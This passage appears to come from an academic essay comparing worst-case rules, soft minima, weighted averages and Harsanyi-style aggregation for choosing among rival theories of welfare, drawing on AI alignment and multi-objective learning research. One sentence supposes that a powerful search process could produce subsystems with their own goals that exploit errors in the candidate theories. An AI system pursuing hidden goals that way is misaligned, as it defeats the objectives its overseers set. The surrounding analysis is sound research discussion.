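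The earlier bet on rain, with an expected gain between −0.5 and 1, shows why. Under some theories the bet's expected gain is below −0.4, so by Caution a certain loss of 0.4 is at least as good as the bet. The same is true of every certain result above −0.5. But the bet's expected gain is at least −0.5 under every theory, so by Consistency the bet is at least as good as a certain loss of 0.5. The bet is therefore worth exactly −0.5, its lowest expected gain.

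The argument depends mostly on Caution. Gilboa and colleagues call it a much more demanding assumption than Consistency and link it to the common complaint that maximin is too extreme. Without Caution, the decision maker could apply maximin to a smaller set of theories, or even maximize expected value under a single theory, and still respect every unanimous verdict. So the theorem gives a reason to prefer maximin to an average only if one already thinks that, when in doubt, one should choose the certain option.

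### From probabilities to readings of welfare

The theorem describes a decision maker who is unsure what will happen. One of its conditions is that she can rank any two outcomes once she knows them for certain. A government choosing between readings of welfare is unsure how to rank outcomes even when it knows what they will be.

We can still apply the theorem if we treat the correct reading as an unknown fact. Schooling is then like a bet that yields 4.9 if welfare is pleasure and 9 if it is fulfilled desires. The clinics score 6 whichever reading is correct, so they are the certain option. Applying the theorem this way requires all the scores to share one scale, because otherwise "the clinics score the same on every reading" has no meaning. It also requires enough outcomes that score the same on every reading to compare everything else with.

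Plain maximin also requires the set of probabilities to include every way of dividing probability among the readings, including complete confidence in any one of them. Suppose instead that each of the four readings deserves a probability of at least 0.1. In the worst case, the lowest score then has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Schooling is worth 0.7 × 4.9 + 0.1 × (8 + 9 + 9) = 6.03, just above the 6 for clinics. A government that can rule out near-certainty in any single reading may therefore prefer schooling, even if it accepts Caution.

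Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, proved a similar theorem for a person with a set of utility functions. The options are lotteries over sums of money. For each utility function, the person finds the certain sum that is as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. Someone who thinks that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anywhere from $3,500 to $4,500 would pay at most $3,500 for it.

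Money makes the utility functions comparable here, since on all of them more money is better and a certain $3,500 is worth $3,500. Readings of welfare have no such common unit. One could ask how many extra years of healthy life would be as good as the schooling programme on each reading, and use the smallest answer. But this assumes that an extra year is equally good on every reading, which is a choice of scale. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Fabio Maccheroni that takes the minimum of the expected utilities themselves. This model is closer to plain maximin over candidates, because even a certain outcome can have different scores under different utility functions.

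### The soft minimum

A standard formula for the soft minimum is

S(x) = −(1/k) log[(1/n) Σ exp(−k uᵢ(x))],

where log is the natural logarithm and k is the sharpness, a positive number that sets how close the result is to the plain minimum. The exponential turns low scores into large numbers, so they dominate the average, and the logarithm turns the result back into a score. For schooling at k = 1, the four exponentials are about 0.00745, 0.00034, 0.00012 and 0.00012. Their average is 0.00201, which gives a soft minimum of 6.21. An outcome with the same score on every candidate has that score as its soft minimum, so schooling is as good as an outcome that scores 6.21 on all four.

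To see what happens as k grows, write m for the lowest score and take it out of the sum:

S(x) = m − (1/k) log[(1/n) Σ exp(−k(uᵢ(x) − m))].

Each term of the sum is at most 1, and the term for the lowest score is exactly 1, so the bracket lies between 1/n and 1. The soft minimum therefore lies between m and m + (log n)/k, and it approaches m as k grows. When k is close to zero, exp(−kuᵢ) is close to 1 − kuᵢ, so the bracket is close to 1 minus k times the average score. Its logarithm is then close to −k times the average, so the soft minimum approaches the average.

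| Sharpness k | Mood drug | Clinics | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.50 | 6 | 7.73 |
| 0.5 | 4.29 | 6 | 6.90 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 6 | 5.59 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 6 | 5.04 |
| Infinite (maximin) | 2 | 6 | 4.9 |

The choice changes from schooling to clinics near k = 1.23. The drug falls below the clinics much earlier, near k = 0.1. Schooling ranks above the present state until k reaches about 13.9, so even a fairly sharp soft minimum allows the small loss of pleasure that the unanimity rule forbids.

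If one candidate's score is a point below another's, a sharpness of k makes a small gain on the lower score count eᵏ times as much as the same gain on the higher one. That is 2.7 times at k = 1, 3.4 times at k = 1.23 and 7.4 times at k = 2. The government could therefore choose k by asking how much more a gain should matter on a reading where people are one point worse off. The choice depends on the scale of the scores, so if every score were ten times as large, k would have to be a tenth as large to give the same ranking.

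Probabilities can replace the equal weights 1/n. If the government assigns a probability of 0.1 to pleasure and 0.3 to each of the other readings, schooling rises from 6.21 to 6.99 at k = 1. The probabilities matter less as the sharpness increases, and plain maximin does not use them, so a reading with a probability of one in a thousand can determine the result.

Smoothness also helps systems that learn in small steps. The plain minimum has a kink wherever a different objective becomes the lowest, and the best direction to move in changes abruptly there. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) tests ways of steering a generative model towards outputs that do well on several objectives. Its guarantee of improvement covers only smooth combinations of the objectives, and one version of the method became unreliable at large steps when it used an unsmoothed minimum. Its formula for the smooth minimum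 leaves out the 1/n, which lowers every value by (log n)/k and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Other smooth rules

Armstrong's smooth minimum is a weighted average in which low scores get exponentially larger weights. With equal prior weights it is

A(x) = Σ uᵢ exp(−k uᵢ) / Σ exp(−k uᵢ),

with k = 1 in Armstrong's version. It gives schooling 5.16 and so picks the clinics. This formula has a serious fault. If schooling gave people even more of what they want, and the score for fulfilled desires rose from 9 to 10, the value of schooling would fall to 5.12. The higher score gets less weight, so the average moves towards the low score for pleasure. The same happens with any score more than 1/k above the weighted average. A system that maximized A could therefore turn down a Pareto improvement, which is hard to accept in a rule meant to be cautious.

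*Backward through Time, Algebraically* (2026) runs into the same problem and replaces the weighted average with the log-average formula of the soft minimum. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had recommended that formula for a different reason. They used both formulas as soft maxima, which favour high values, in systems that learn by trial and error. In a simple problem with two states, a system that used the exponentially weighted average kept bouncing between two solutions and never settled on stable estimates. Asadi and Littman proved that the log-average never falls when a score rises. They also proved that changing every score by at most some amount changes the result by no more than that amount, so if each welfare score is off by at most 0.3, the soft minimum is too.

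Power means are another family between the average and the minimum:

Mₚ(x) = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ(x)ᵖ]^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, which the Human Development Index uses to combine its components. As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses power means to balance the interests of different users. The ordinary average is higher when two users get 10 and 0 than when both get 4. Power means with p below 1 satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving a point from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement as long as the gap between them shrinks.

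Adding up the logarithms of the scores, as Armstrong suggested in the AXRP interview, gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Both methods penalize low scores fairly mildly. The geometric mean still puts schooling first at 7.51, followed by clinics at 6 and the drug at 5.48. A power mean doesn't put the clinics first until p falls to about −6.5.

The table shows how a further gain outside the lowest score affects each rule's result, when schooling's score for fulfilled desires rises from 9 to 10.

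| Rule | Schooling now | With desires at 10 | Choice among the original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.725 | 7.975 | Schooling |
| Geometric mean | 7.507 | 7.707 | Schooling |
| Sum of logarithms | 8.063 | 8.168 | Schooling |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 6.211 | 6.221 | Schooling |
| Exponentially weighted average, k = 1 | 5.156 | 5.124 | Clinics |
| Maximin | 4.9 | 4.9 | Clinics |

The gain raises the soft minimum only slightly, because fulfilled desires already score 4.1 points more than pleasure. Under leximin, the gain matters only if it breaks a tie. *DPRM* (2026), a paper on generative models, instead adds a small multiple of the weighted average to a worst-case score, so that ties go to the option with the larger average benefit.

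Exponential and power formulas respond differently when we add a constant to every score or multiply every score by one. Economists use both formulas to measure how bad an unequal distribution of income is. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) evaluates an unequal distribution by the equal income that would be just as good. With the exponential formula, that income rises by the same sum if everyone gets a fixed extra sum, while with the power mean it doubles if all incomes double. Similarly, the soft minimum gives the same ranking if we add a constant to all the welfare scores, and power means give the same ranking if we multiply all the scores by a positive constant. Power means also have trouble with zero and negative scores, so they need a scale on which every score is positive.

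### When outcomes are uncertain

If a policy has several possible outcomes, we have to decide whether to average over them before or after taking the minimum. Suppose the government draws lots, with a 30% chance of introducing the drug and a 70% chance of expanding schooling. The expected scores are 6.43 for pleasure, 8.3 for life satisfaction, 7.8 for fulfilled desires and 6.9 for objective goods. The lottery ranks above the clinics on every candidate, and also under maximin if we compare the lowest expected scores (6.43 against 6). If we instead find the lowest score of each outcome first and then average, the lottery is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4.9 = 4.03, so it ranks below the clinics, which still score 6.

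In the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, each score is averaged over a gamble's possible outcomes before the scores are combined, which is why maximin respects unanimous preferences between gambles. Fan and colleagues combine the scores within each outcome and then average, because a policy that favours one user today and another tomorrow could look fair on average while being unfair every time. They show that maximizing the expected geometric mean is hard even to approximate, while an efficient method exists for the geometric mean of expected scores. For rival readings of welfare, averaging first seems more natural if each reading already ranks gambles. But after a gamble between the drug and schooling, the government would end up with one or the other, and each leaves people worse off than now on some reading.

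The lottery also shows that no weighted average can rank the clinics first. Whatever the weights, the lottery's weighted average is above 6. That figure is an average of the drug's and schooling's own weighted averages, so at least one of those must also be above 6. A government that wants to be able to choose a compromise like the clinics therefore needs a different kind of rule.

### Zero points and units

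Maximin compares one candidate's score with another's, so the option it selects depends on where each scale starts. Suppose we add 2 to every pleasure score. The order of the options on the pleasure scale and the differences between them stay the same. But schooling now scores 6.9, 8, 9 and 9, while the clinics score 8, 6, 6 and 6. The lowest scores are 6.9 and 6, so maximin switches to schooling. An ordinary average avoids this problem because the extra 2 points raise every option's average by the same amount.

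Changing one candidate's unit can also change the choice. The geometric mean is an exception, as Fan and colleagues point out, because multiplying one candidate's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by ten. But its ranking still depends on where zero is set. Adding 2 to every score for objective goods raises the drug's geometric mean to 6.51 and the clinics' to 6.45, so the drug overtakes the clinics.

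Normalization puts the candidates on one scale by choosing a zero and a unit for each. One common method sets each candidate's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1. Another subtracts the average score across the options and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A third sets the baseline to 0, so that scores measure gains and losses. The table includes the drills as an extra option that nobody would choose. They score 0 for pleasure and 5 on everything else.

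| Scale | Lowest score, clinics | Lowest score, schooling | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6 | 4.9 | Clinics |
| Pleasure raised by 2 | 6 | 6.9 | Schooling |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0.22 | 0 | Clinics |
| The same, with drills on the menu | 0.25 | 0.49 | Schooling |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | −0.63 | −0.76 | Clinics |
| Baseline 0 | 1 | −0.1 | Clinics |

A scale based on the worst and best options lets an irrelevant proposal decide the result. Once the drills are included, schooling is no longer the worst option for pleasure, so its pleasure score rises from 0 to 0.49. Anyone who can add proposals can exploit this. Scaling by the standard deviation has the same defect, since it also depends on which options are available.

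Setting the baseline to 0 avoids this. It also gives any option that improves every score a positive minimum, and any option that lowers a score a negative one, whatever the units. The units then matter only for choosing among options that improve every score, or among options that each lower at least one. But maximin will never choose an option that lowers any score over the baseline, so it is as paralyzed as the unanimity rule. A soft minimum on the same scale can still choose schooling.

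Another option is to use fixed reference points, such as 0 for the worst possible life and 10 for the best. These don't depend on the menu, but someone has to decide that the best life according to hedonism is as good as the best life according to an objective-list theory. Learning systems often estimate the reference points during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each objective by the lowest and highest results so far. This is convenient, but the scale changes whenever a result falls outside the previous range.

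None of these methods is neutral. Fixed reference points seem better to me than scales based on the available options, because people can at least argue about them in advance.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret on a reading is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets on that reading. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best score is 10 on pleasure and 9 on each of the other readings.

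| Option | Regrets (pleasure, satisfaction, desires, objective goods) | Largest regret | Largest regret without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Mood drug | 0, 0, 4, 7 | 7 | not available |
| Clinics | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Schooling | 5.1, 1, 0, 0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

With all the options available, the rule picks the clinics. If the government bans the drug, the best available score for pleasure drops from 10 to 6, and the largest regret for schooling falls to 1.1. The rule then picks schooling. It is odd that banning a drug the government was never going to introduce should change its choice from clinics to schooling.

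Adding 2 to every pleasure score doesn't affect minimax regret, because the best pleasure score also rises by 2. Minimax regret therefore requires comparable units but not comparable zero points. Plain maximin requires the scores themselves to be comparable, but its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Engineers often use a rule between the two, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 10 on every candidate and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 minus the lowest score, so the rule is maximin. If the ideal is instead the best available score on each candidate, the rule is minimax regret. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) studies a smooth version and proves, under its assumptions, that the best outcome under this version is always a Pareto optimum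 and that some choice of weights reaches each Pareto optimum.

### An early test on learning systems

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested smooth rules on software agents in four small grid worlds. Each agent had a performance objective, such as delivering bottles quickly, and an alignment objective, which penalized side effects. In Breakable Bottles, an agent that carries two bottles may drop one, which then breaks. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner for good. In Doors, the quickest route leaves doors open.

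The most successful new rule transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

f(x) = log(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

The split rule counts gains roughly as a sum of logarithms does, and losses as a soft minimum with k = 1 does. With the baseline at 0, it scores the government's options at 4.50 for schooling, 2.77 for clinics and −15.7 for the drug. Smith and colleagues also tested the exponential formula for both gains and losses. That version ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as a soft minimum with k = 1 does, but the split rule did best in a wider range of tasks.

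They compared the rule with a plain sum and with an earlier method that first raises the alignment objective to a set threshold and then maximizes performance. The table gives average scores on a separate measure that combines performance with penalties for side effects, over 5,000 training episodes, repeated 100 times.

| Task | Split rule | Threshold method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
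| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

The split rule beat the threshold method in three tasks and failed badly in Sokoban. After training, the best new rule and the threshold method differed very little, so the advantage was mostly in making fewer mistakes while learning. This is probably because the threshold method ignores performance until alignment reaches its threshold. When Smith and colleagues rounded the objectives coarsely, which made the split rule insensitive to small changes too, its results in Breakable Bottles got worse.

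They also multiplied the objectives by factors from 0.01 to 100, with results less favourable to smooth rules. With the alignment penalty ten times as large, the split rule scored 10.92 in Sokoban, so its failure there was largely due to scale. But a plain sum with the penalty 100 times as large did well in all four tasks, scoring 6.05, 27.42, 3.95 and 10.86 in the order of the table. Choosing the right scale seems to have mattered at least as much as choosing a cautious formula.

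The results also depended on where the agent applied the formula. In the main experiment, it transformed its estimates of total future reward. When it transformed the reward at each step instead, the split rule lost its advantage in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the threshold method in Doors.

These tasks are very different from combining rival readings of welfare. Each agent had only two objectives, one for its job and one for a side effect, whereas rival readings are accounts of the same thing. The team later added tasks in which an agent had to balance food, drink and gold. When gold was plentiful, the split rule gave up a little food and drink for much more gold. A purely exponential rule collected less gold because it hardly rewards gains once a score is high.

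Smooth worst-case rules have since become a practical tool for training systems with several objectives, and researchers have also applied worst-case training to language models. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) compared methods on its set of resource allocation problems and found that a smooth shortfall rule was the most robust where a weighted sum can't reach the best compromises, such as the clinics. The rule needs an ideal point, which isn't known in advance, so the system uses an estimate and keeps updating it.

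## Whether the worst case is a safer guide than a weighted average

The main alternative to a worst-case rule is a weighted average, which multiplies each candidate reading's score by the probability that the reading is correct and adds the results. A weighted average can also be cautious, because it counts a possible disaster in proportion to how likely and how bad it is, whereas a worst-case rule counts the disaster in full however unlikely it is.

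Much of the debate between the two methods is about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Neth gives a simple model in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. A world with 3 of each has a value of 6. Someone who can't measure beauty and maximizes happiness alone ends up with no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. The two sides disagree about whether averaging several imperfect measures protects against this or a stricter rule is needed.

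### Building the caution into the average

Armstrong, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, argues that anyone with a good reason to use a minimum can put that reason into a weighted average instead. If the government fears the mood drug because a score of 2 for objective goods means people have lost most of their friends, it could subtract 10 points from any score below 3. The drug's equal-weight average would fall from 6.5 to 4, below the 5 of the present state, while schooling would keep its average of 7.725. The government would avoid the drug, as maximin does, without having to reject schooling over a tenth of a point.

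Armstrong's own model sorts the variables that might matter into three classes. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and if one of these falls below zero, the valuable variables count for nothing. The rest, such as the level of suffering, are potentially disastrous if they become very negative. The AI system knows how many variables in each class really matter, but not which ones. Each guess about which ones matter gives a candidate:

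U = (sum of the valuable variables) × H − (sum of e⁻ᵈ over the potentially disastrous variables d),

where H is 1 if all the necessary variables are positive and 0 otherwise. The table compares the average of these candidates with their minimum when n of the N variables in a class really matter and all guesses are equally likely.

| Class | Average of the candidates | Minimum of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
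| Valuable | counts each variable at n/N of its amount | counts only the n lowest variables |
| Necessary | a negative variable cancels n/N of the valuable part | a negative variable cancels all of the valuable part |
| Potentially disastrous | charges n/N of the penalty e⁻ᵈ for each variable | charges the full penalty for the n lowest variables |

The two methods treat disasters similarly, up to a constant factor, and differ most on necessary variables. Armstrong imagines that only one of a trillion trillion variables is really necessary. The minimum treats all of them as necessary and never risks any of them for the sake of the valuable variables.

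The minimum does even worse when a variable is already negative. Suppose one of ten variables is necessary, one of the ten is already negative, and the valuable variables add up to 1,000. The average over the ten candidates is 900, because nine of them are unaffected by the negative variable, but the minimum is 0. Someone offers a one-in-a-million chance of making the negative variable positive, in return for cutting the total from 1,000 to 1. The average would fall to about 0.9. The expected minimum would rise from 0 to 0.000001, so a system that maximized it would accept. It would accept even if the total had started at a billion, so there is no limit to how much value it would give up.

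Armstrong admits to building the average carefully but taking a crude minimum of the same candidates. A minimum over better functions would do better, but designing them would take the same knowledge of trade-offs, and the result would look much like the average. Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven" and allows that a minimum could be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences and can't correct for it. This exception could cover many real cases, because designers who could describe every trade-off would have little need for a cautious rule.

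In Armstrong's model, a wrong estimate of how many variables matter only rescales parts of the average. Leaving a necessary variable out of its class is far worse, because the system may then sacrifice that variable for a small gain elsewhere.

### How an average can abandon a candidate

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, disputes Armstrong's claim that fully accounting for uncertainty about the goal removes the Goodhart problem. Demski points out that a candidate's weight determines how much gain in the other scores makes up for a loss in its own, but doesn't guarantee that candidate any share of the benefits. For example, an option that scored 0 for pleasure and 10 on the other three readings would average 7.5, so the government would choose it over the clinics if schooling weren't available.

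On Demski's first analysis, a candidate needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1 and the correct candidate has weight w. An option with the top score on that candidate averages at least w, and an option that scores 0 on it averages at most 1 − w. If w is below one half, the option that scores 0 can have the higher average. Even a weight of 0.6 guarantees a score of only one third on the correct candidate, because the chosen option's score u on it must satisfy 0.6u + 0.4 ≥ 0.6.

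Sometimes, however, ignoring a candidate is the right choice. Armstrong describes a robot that can move left or right. It assigns 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives 1 point for each turn in the left square, and 49.9% to one that gives 1 point for each turn in the right square. To maximize the average, it goes left and stays there forever. This is better than alternating, even though it looks like a Goodhart failure, because moving between the squares would waste turns. Before anyone knows which function will turn out to be more probable, a policy of following the more probable one has a higher expected score on both functions than alternating.

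Armstrong thinks such behaviour seems wrong for human values because they have diminishing returns, as in the *Mona Lisa* example. If each further turn in a square gives slightly less reward than the last, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Suppose a government divides a budget of 10 between two candidates with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each score equals the money spent on it, spending all 10 on the first gives the highest weighted average. If each score is the logarithm of the money, the best division is 6 for the first and 4 for the second.

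This is also Armstrong's reply to Demski. A candidate with a weight below one half is in danger only if its score is roughly proportional to resources. If the score drops steeply when something essential is missing, the average will protect that candidate. Armstrong adds that the best utility function probably looks like a smooth minimum of several features. Each candidate would then use a smooth minimum to combine things like friendship and fun, and a weighted average can combine the candidates.

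But the reply depends on correctly specifying how every candidate's score rises with spending. Suppose two candidates have equal weights, and one's score is the logarithm of the money spent on it while the other's is the amount itself. With a budget of 10, the average is highest when 1 is spent on the first candidate and 9 on the second. With a budget of 1,000, the split is 1 and 999. Even one flawed candidate without diminishing returns can therefore receive nearly the whole budget.

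The weights can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Learning methods usually favour simple functions, so a complicated but correct account of welfare may get too little weight. A candidate that is hard to satisfy will also attract less effort than one that is easy to satisfy, though rescaling the scores can reduce this effect. But errors in the weights matter less when one option can score fairly well on several candidates. In a variant of the robot example, one location scores 0.7 on the more probable function and 0.5 on the other. The robot stays there because the average of about 0.60 is higher than the 0.501 on the left.

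Demski mentions another way to protect candidates, which is to take a weighted geometric mean of their scores by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. One score of zero makes the whole product zero, so the system would never choose an option that scores zero on any candidate if another option scored above zero on all of them. As with the unweighted version, the result depends on where each scale puts its zero.

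### Flawed candidates and flawed probabilities

Demski's more basic objection is that an average of several slightly wrong functions is another slightly wrong function. In unfamiliar situations, where the concept of welfare splits into different readings, a system that searches hard for a high average may find a strange option whose extremely high scores on several candidates outweigh its scores on the rest. Demski concedes that plausible candidates probably overlap a good deal with the correct one, which should limit the harm, but nobody has shown by how much.

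In principle, accurate probabilities would solve this. *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, starts from the fact that the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. An agent that knows how the errors behave can correct for this. The team simulated options whose estimates had errors of varying size and found that the options with the highest estimates were not the best choices. For very high estimates, the expected true value fell back to the overall average, because an extreme estimate was mostly a sign of a large error. An agent with correct beliefs would avoid those options. But if its beliefs about the errors are wrong, its corrected estimates are also imperfect targets, and Goodhart's law applies to them too.

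Probabilistic methods also tend to need what Demski calls realizability, the assumption that at least one of the candidates is correct. Armstrong agrees, and would meet this requirement by defining human preferences as the output of a specified process and including an enormous set of candidates. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function for such a process to find. The worst-case rule also depends on the choice of candidates, since it can't protect something that all of them leave out.

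A commenter on Demski's essay suggests a weaker requirement. The correct candidate can be missing, as long as every option it would veto is vetoed by some candidate in the set. This is an advantage of the unanimity rule, because in an average the other candidates can outweigh a single veto.

### When somebody chooses the worst case

A comment on Armstrong's essay describes a case where averaging over fixed probabilities goes wrong. An enemy has a limited number of landmines and places them where a vehicle is most likely to drive over one. Suppose there are three roads and one mine, and the driver believes the chances that each road is mined are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging always favours the third road, so an enemy who understands this will mine it. A driver who plans for the worst the enemy could do will instead pick a road at random, with equal chances, so that the risk is one third wherever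 the mine is.

Demski notes that a guarantee that holds for every candidate theory of welfare has the same mathematical form as a game against an opponent who picks the theory. Nobody chooses the correct theory in order to defeat a government, but real opponents are possible. A powerful search process could produce subsystems with their own goals, which would exploit errors in the candidate theories. More ordinarily, a company could design its product to score well on a government's published weights.

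Allowing lotteries brings the worst-case rule closer to a weighted average. The lottery with the highest minimum expected score gives the drug a 34% chance and schooling a 66% chance. Its expected score is 6.63 on both pleasure and objective goods, and higher on the other readings. The same lottery maximizes a weighted average that puts 0.58 on pleasure and 0.42 on objective goods, since the drug and schooling both score 6.63 on those weights and clinics score 6. The worst-case rule therefore acts like an average whose weights depend on the available options and favour the readings most at risk of a low score.

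This is an instance of a general result. Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), consider a system that acts for two people and can randomize. The system's policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities if and only if no other policy is better for both people.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved a theorem about combining the interests of different people in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) states the theorem with four assumptions about how each person, and the overall judgement, should rank prospects, which are outcomes or gambles over outcomes. Completeness rules out the unranked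 pairs that Bewley allowed, and Transitivity rules out cycles like those of near-unanimity. Under Independence, if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Under Continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

Under a further assumption, Ex-Ante Pareto, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. By the theorem, the overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994).

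*A fungibility theorem* applies a similar argument to a list of values that one agent cares about, so the individuals need not be people. For two candidates, the proof is short. Put each candidate's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let W(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome with scores a and b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Compare two gambles:

- an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b)

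Both gambles have expected scores of a/2 and b/2, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good. The other assumptions allow us to value a gamble by its expected W, which gives

½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

The outcome (a, 0) is also as good on both candidates as a gamble with probability a of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0). So W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), and similarly W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1). Writing w₁ and w₂ for the two constants, we get

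W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

This proof assumes that outcomes such as (1, 0) are possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless in ethical theory, which can consider imaginary cases. It is less obviously harmless for readings of welfare, since a life could hardly score highest on fulfilled desires and lowest on everything else. But mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem without the assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

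The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it allows caution inside each candidate, which is where Armstrong suggested it belongs. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent how a person ranks gambles and need not be amounts of well-being. If a hedonist view values gambles by the expected square root of pleasure, the square root goes into the sum, so gains count for more when pleasure is low.

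The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. In an example by Desai and colleagues, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure it will see green. Giving the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green has an expected value of 27 for each, so both prefer this bet to sharing. As the robot makes observations, it must give more weight to whoever predicted them better. This complication doesn't usually arise with rival readings of welfare, because they can all be applied to the same forecast.

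### What each rule gives up

Suppose one outcome scores 10 on the first candidate and 2 on the second, and another scores 2 on the first and 10 on the second. An even gamble between these outcomes has an expected score of 6 on each candidate, so it ranks above a certain outcome that scores 5 on both. But whichever outcome the gamble produces, the lower of its two scores is 2. As with the earlier lottery between the drug and schooling, a worst-case rule favours the gamble if it takes the minimum of the expected scores, but favours the certain outcome if it takes the minimum within each outcome before averaging.

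| Rule | Gamble | Certain (5, 5) | Assumption the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 6 | 5 | none |
| Expected minimum | 2 | 5 | Ex-Ante Pareto |
| Minimum of expected scores | 6 | 5 | Independence |
| Unanimity rule | permitted | baseline | Completeness |

A defender of the expected minimum can point out that the government already knows it will wish it had (5, 5), whether it gets (10, 2) or (2, 10). Several philosophers and economists accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. This position is more plausible when the scores belong to two people, because one of them will be badly off after the coin toss. If the scores instead belong to two rival theories and only one is correct, the gamble has an expected score of 6 on the correct theory, whichever it is. The defence is stronger if each theory describes part of what matters, because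 people will then lack something important after either result.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers overall scores that violate Pareto by at most ε, meaning that if every individual ranks x at least as high as y, x's overall score is at most ε below y's. Such a score is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum plus a constant. For two candidates with scores from 0 to 10, the expected minimum has an ε of 5. It is 0 for an even gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and 5 for a certain (5, 5), though both candidates rank the two equally. A soft minimum has a smaller ε, about 1.5 at a sharpness of 0.13. At that sharpness, the expected soft minimum ranks an even gamble between (10, 2) and (2, 10) just above a certain (5, 5).

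Taking the minimum of expected scores respects the candidates' agreement about the gamble but violates Independence. On this rule, (5, 5) is better than (2, 10), but mixing each with an even chance of (10, 2) gives expected scores of (7.5, 3.5) and (6, 6), which reverses the ranking. Leximin on expected scores also violates Continuity. It ranks (6, 7) above (6, 6), but ranks (6, 6) above a gamble that yields (6, 7) with even a one-in-a-billion risk of (0, 0).

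Violating Independence can leave a government worse off. A government that follows this rule chooses the gamble over (5, 5). After the coin toss, it has (10, 2) or (2, 10), so its lowest score is 2. If someone then offers to exchange the result for (4.5, 4.5), it accepts and ends up with 4.5 on each candidate, when it could have had 5 from the start.

The government could avoid this by committing in advance to keep the result. But it then needs a reason to stand by a choice that its rule now ranks lower. Critics of Independence, such as the economist Peter Diamond, have usually appealed to fairness, since a coin toss gives each person a chance. Theories of welfare have no claim to a fair chance, so hedging is the better reason. The gamble offers an expected 6 on both theories, while (10, 2) offers 10 on one and only 2 on the other.

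The unanimity rule satisfies Ex-Ante Pareto but gives up Completeness, since it leaves (10, 2) and (5, 5) unranked. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) shows that, without Completeness, a set of weighted sums represents the overall ranking instead of a single one. The individual rankings may be incomplete too, as when an objective-list theory can't compare friendship with knowledge. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends the result to agreements in which some individuals reserve judgement, and again derives weighted sums.

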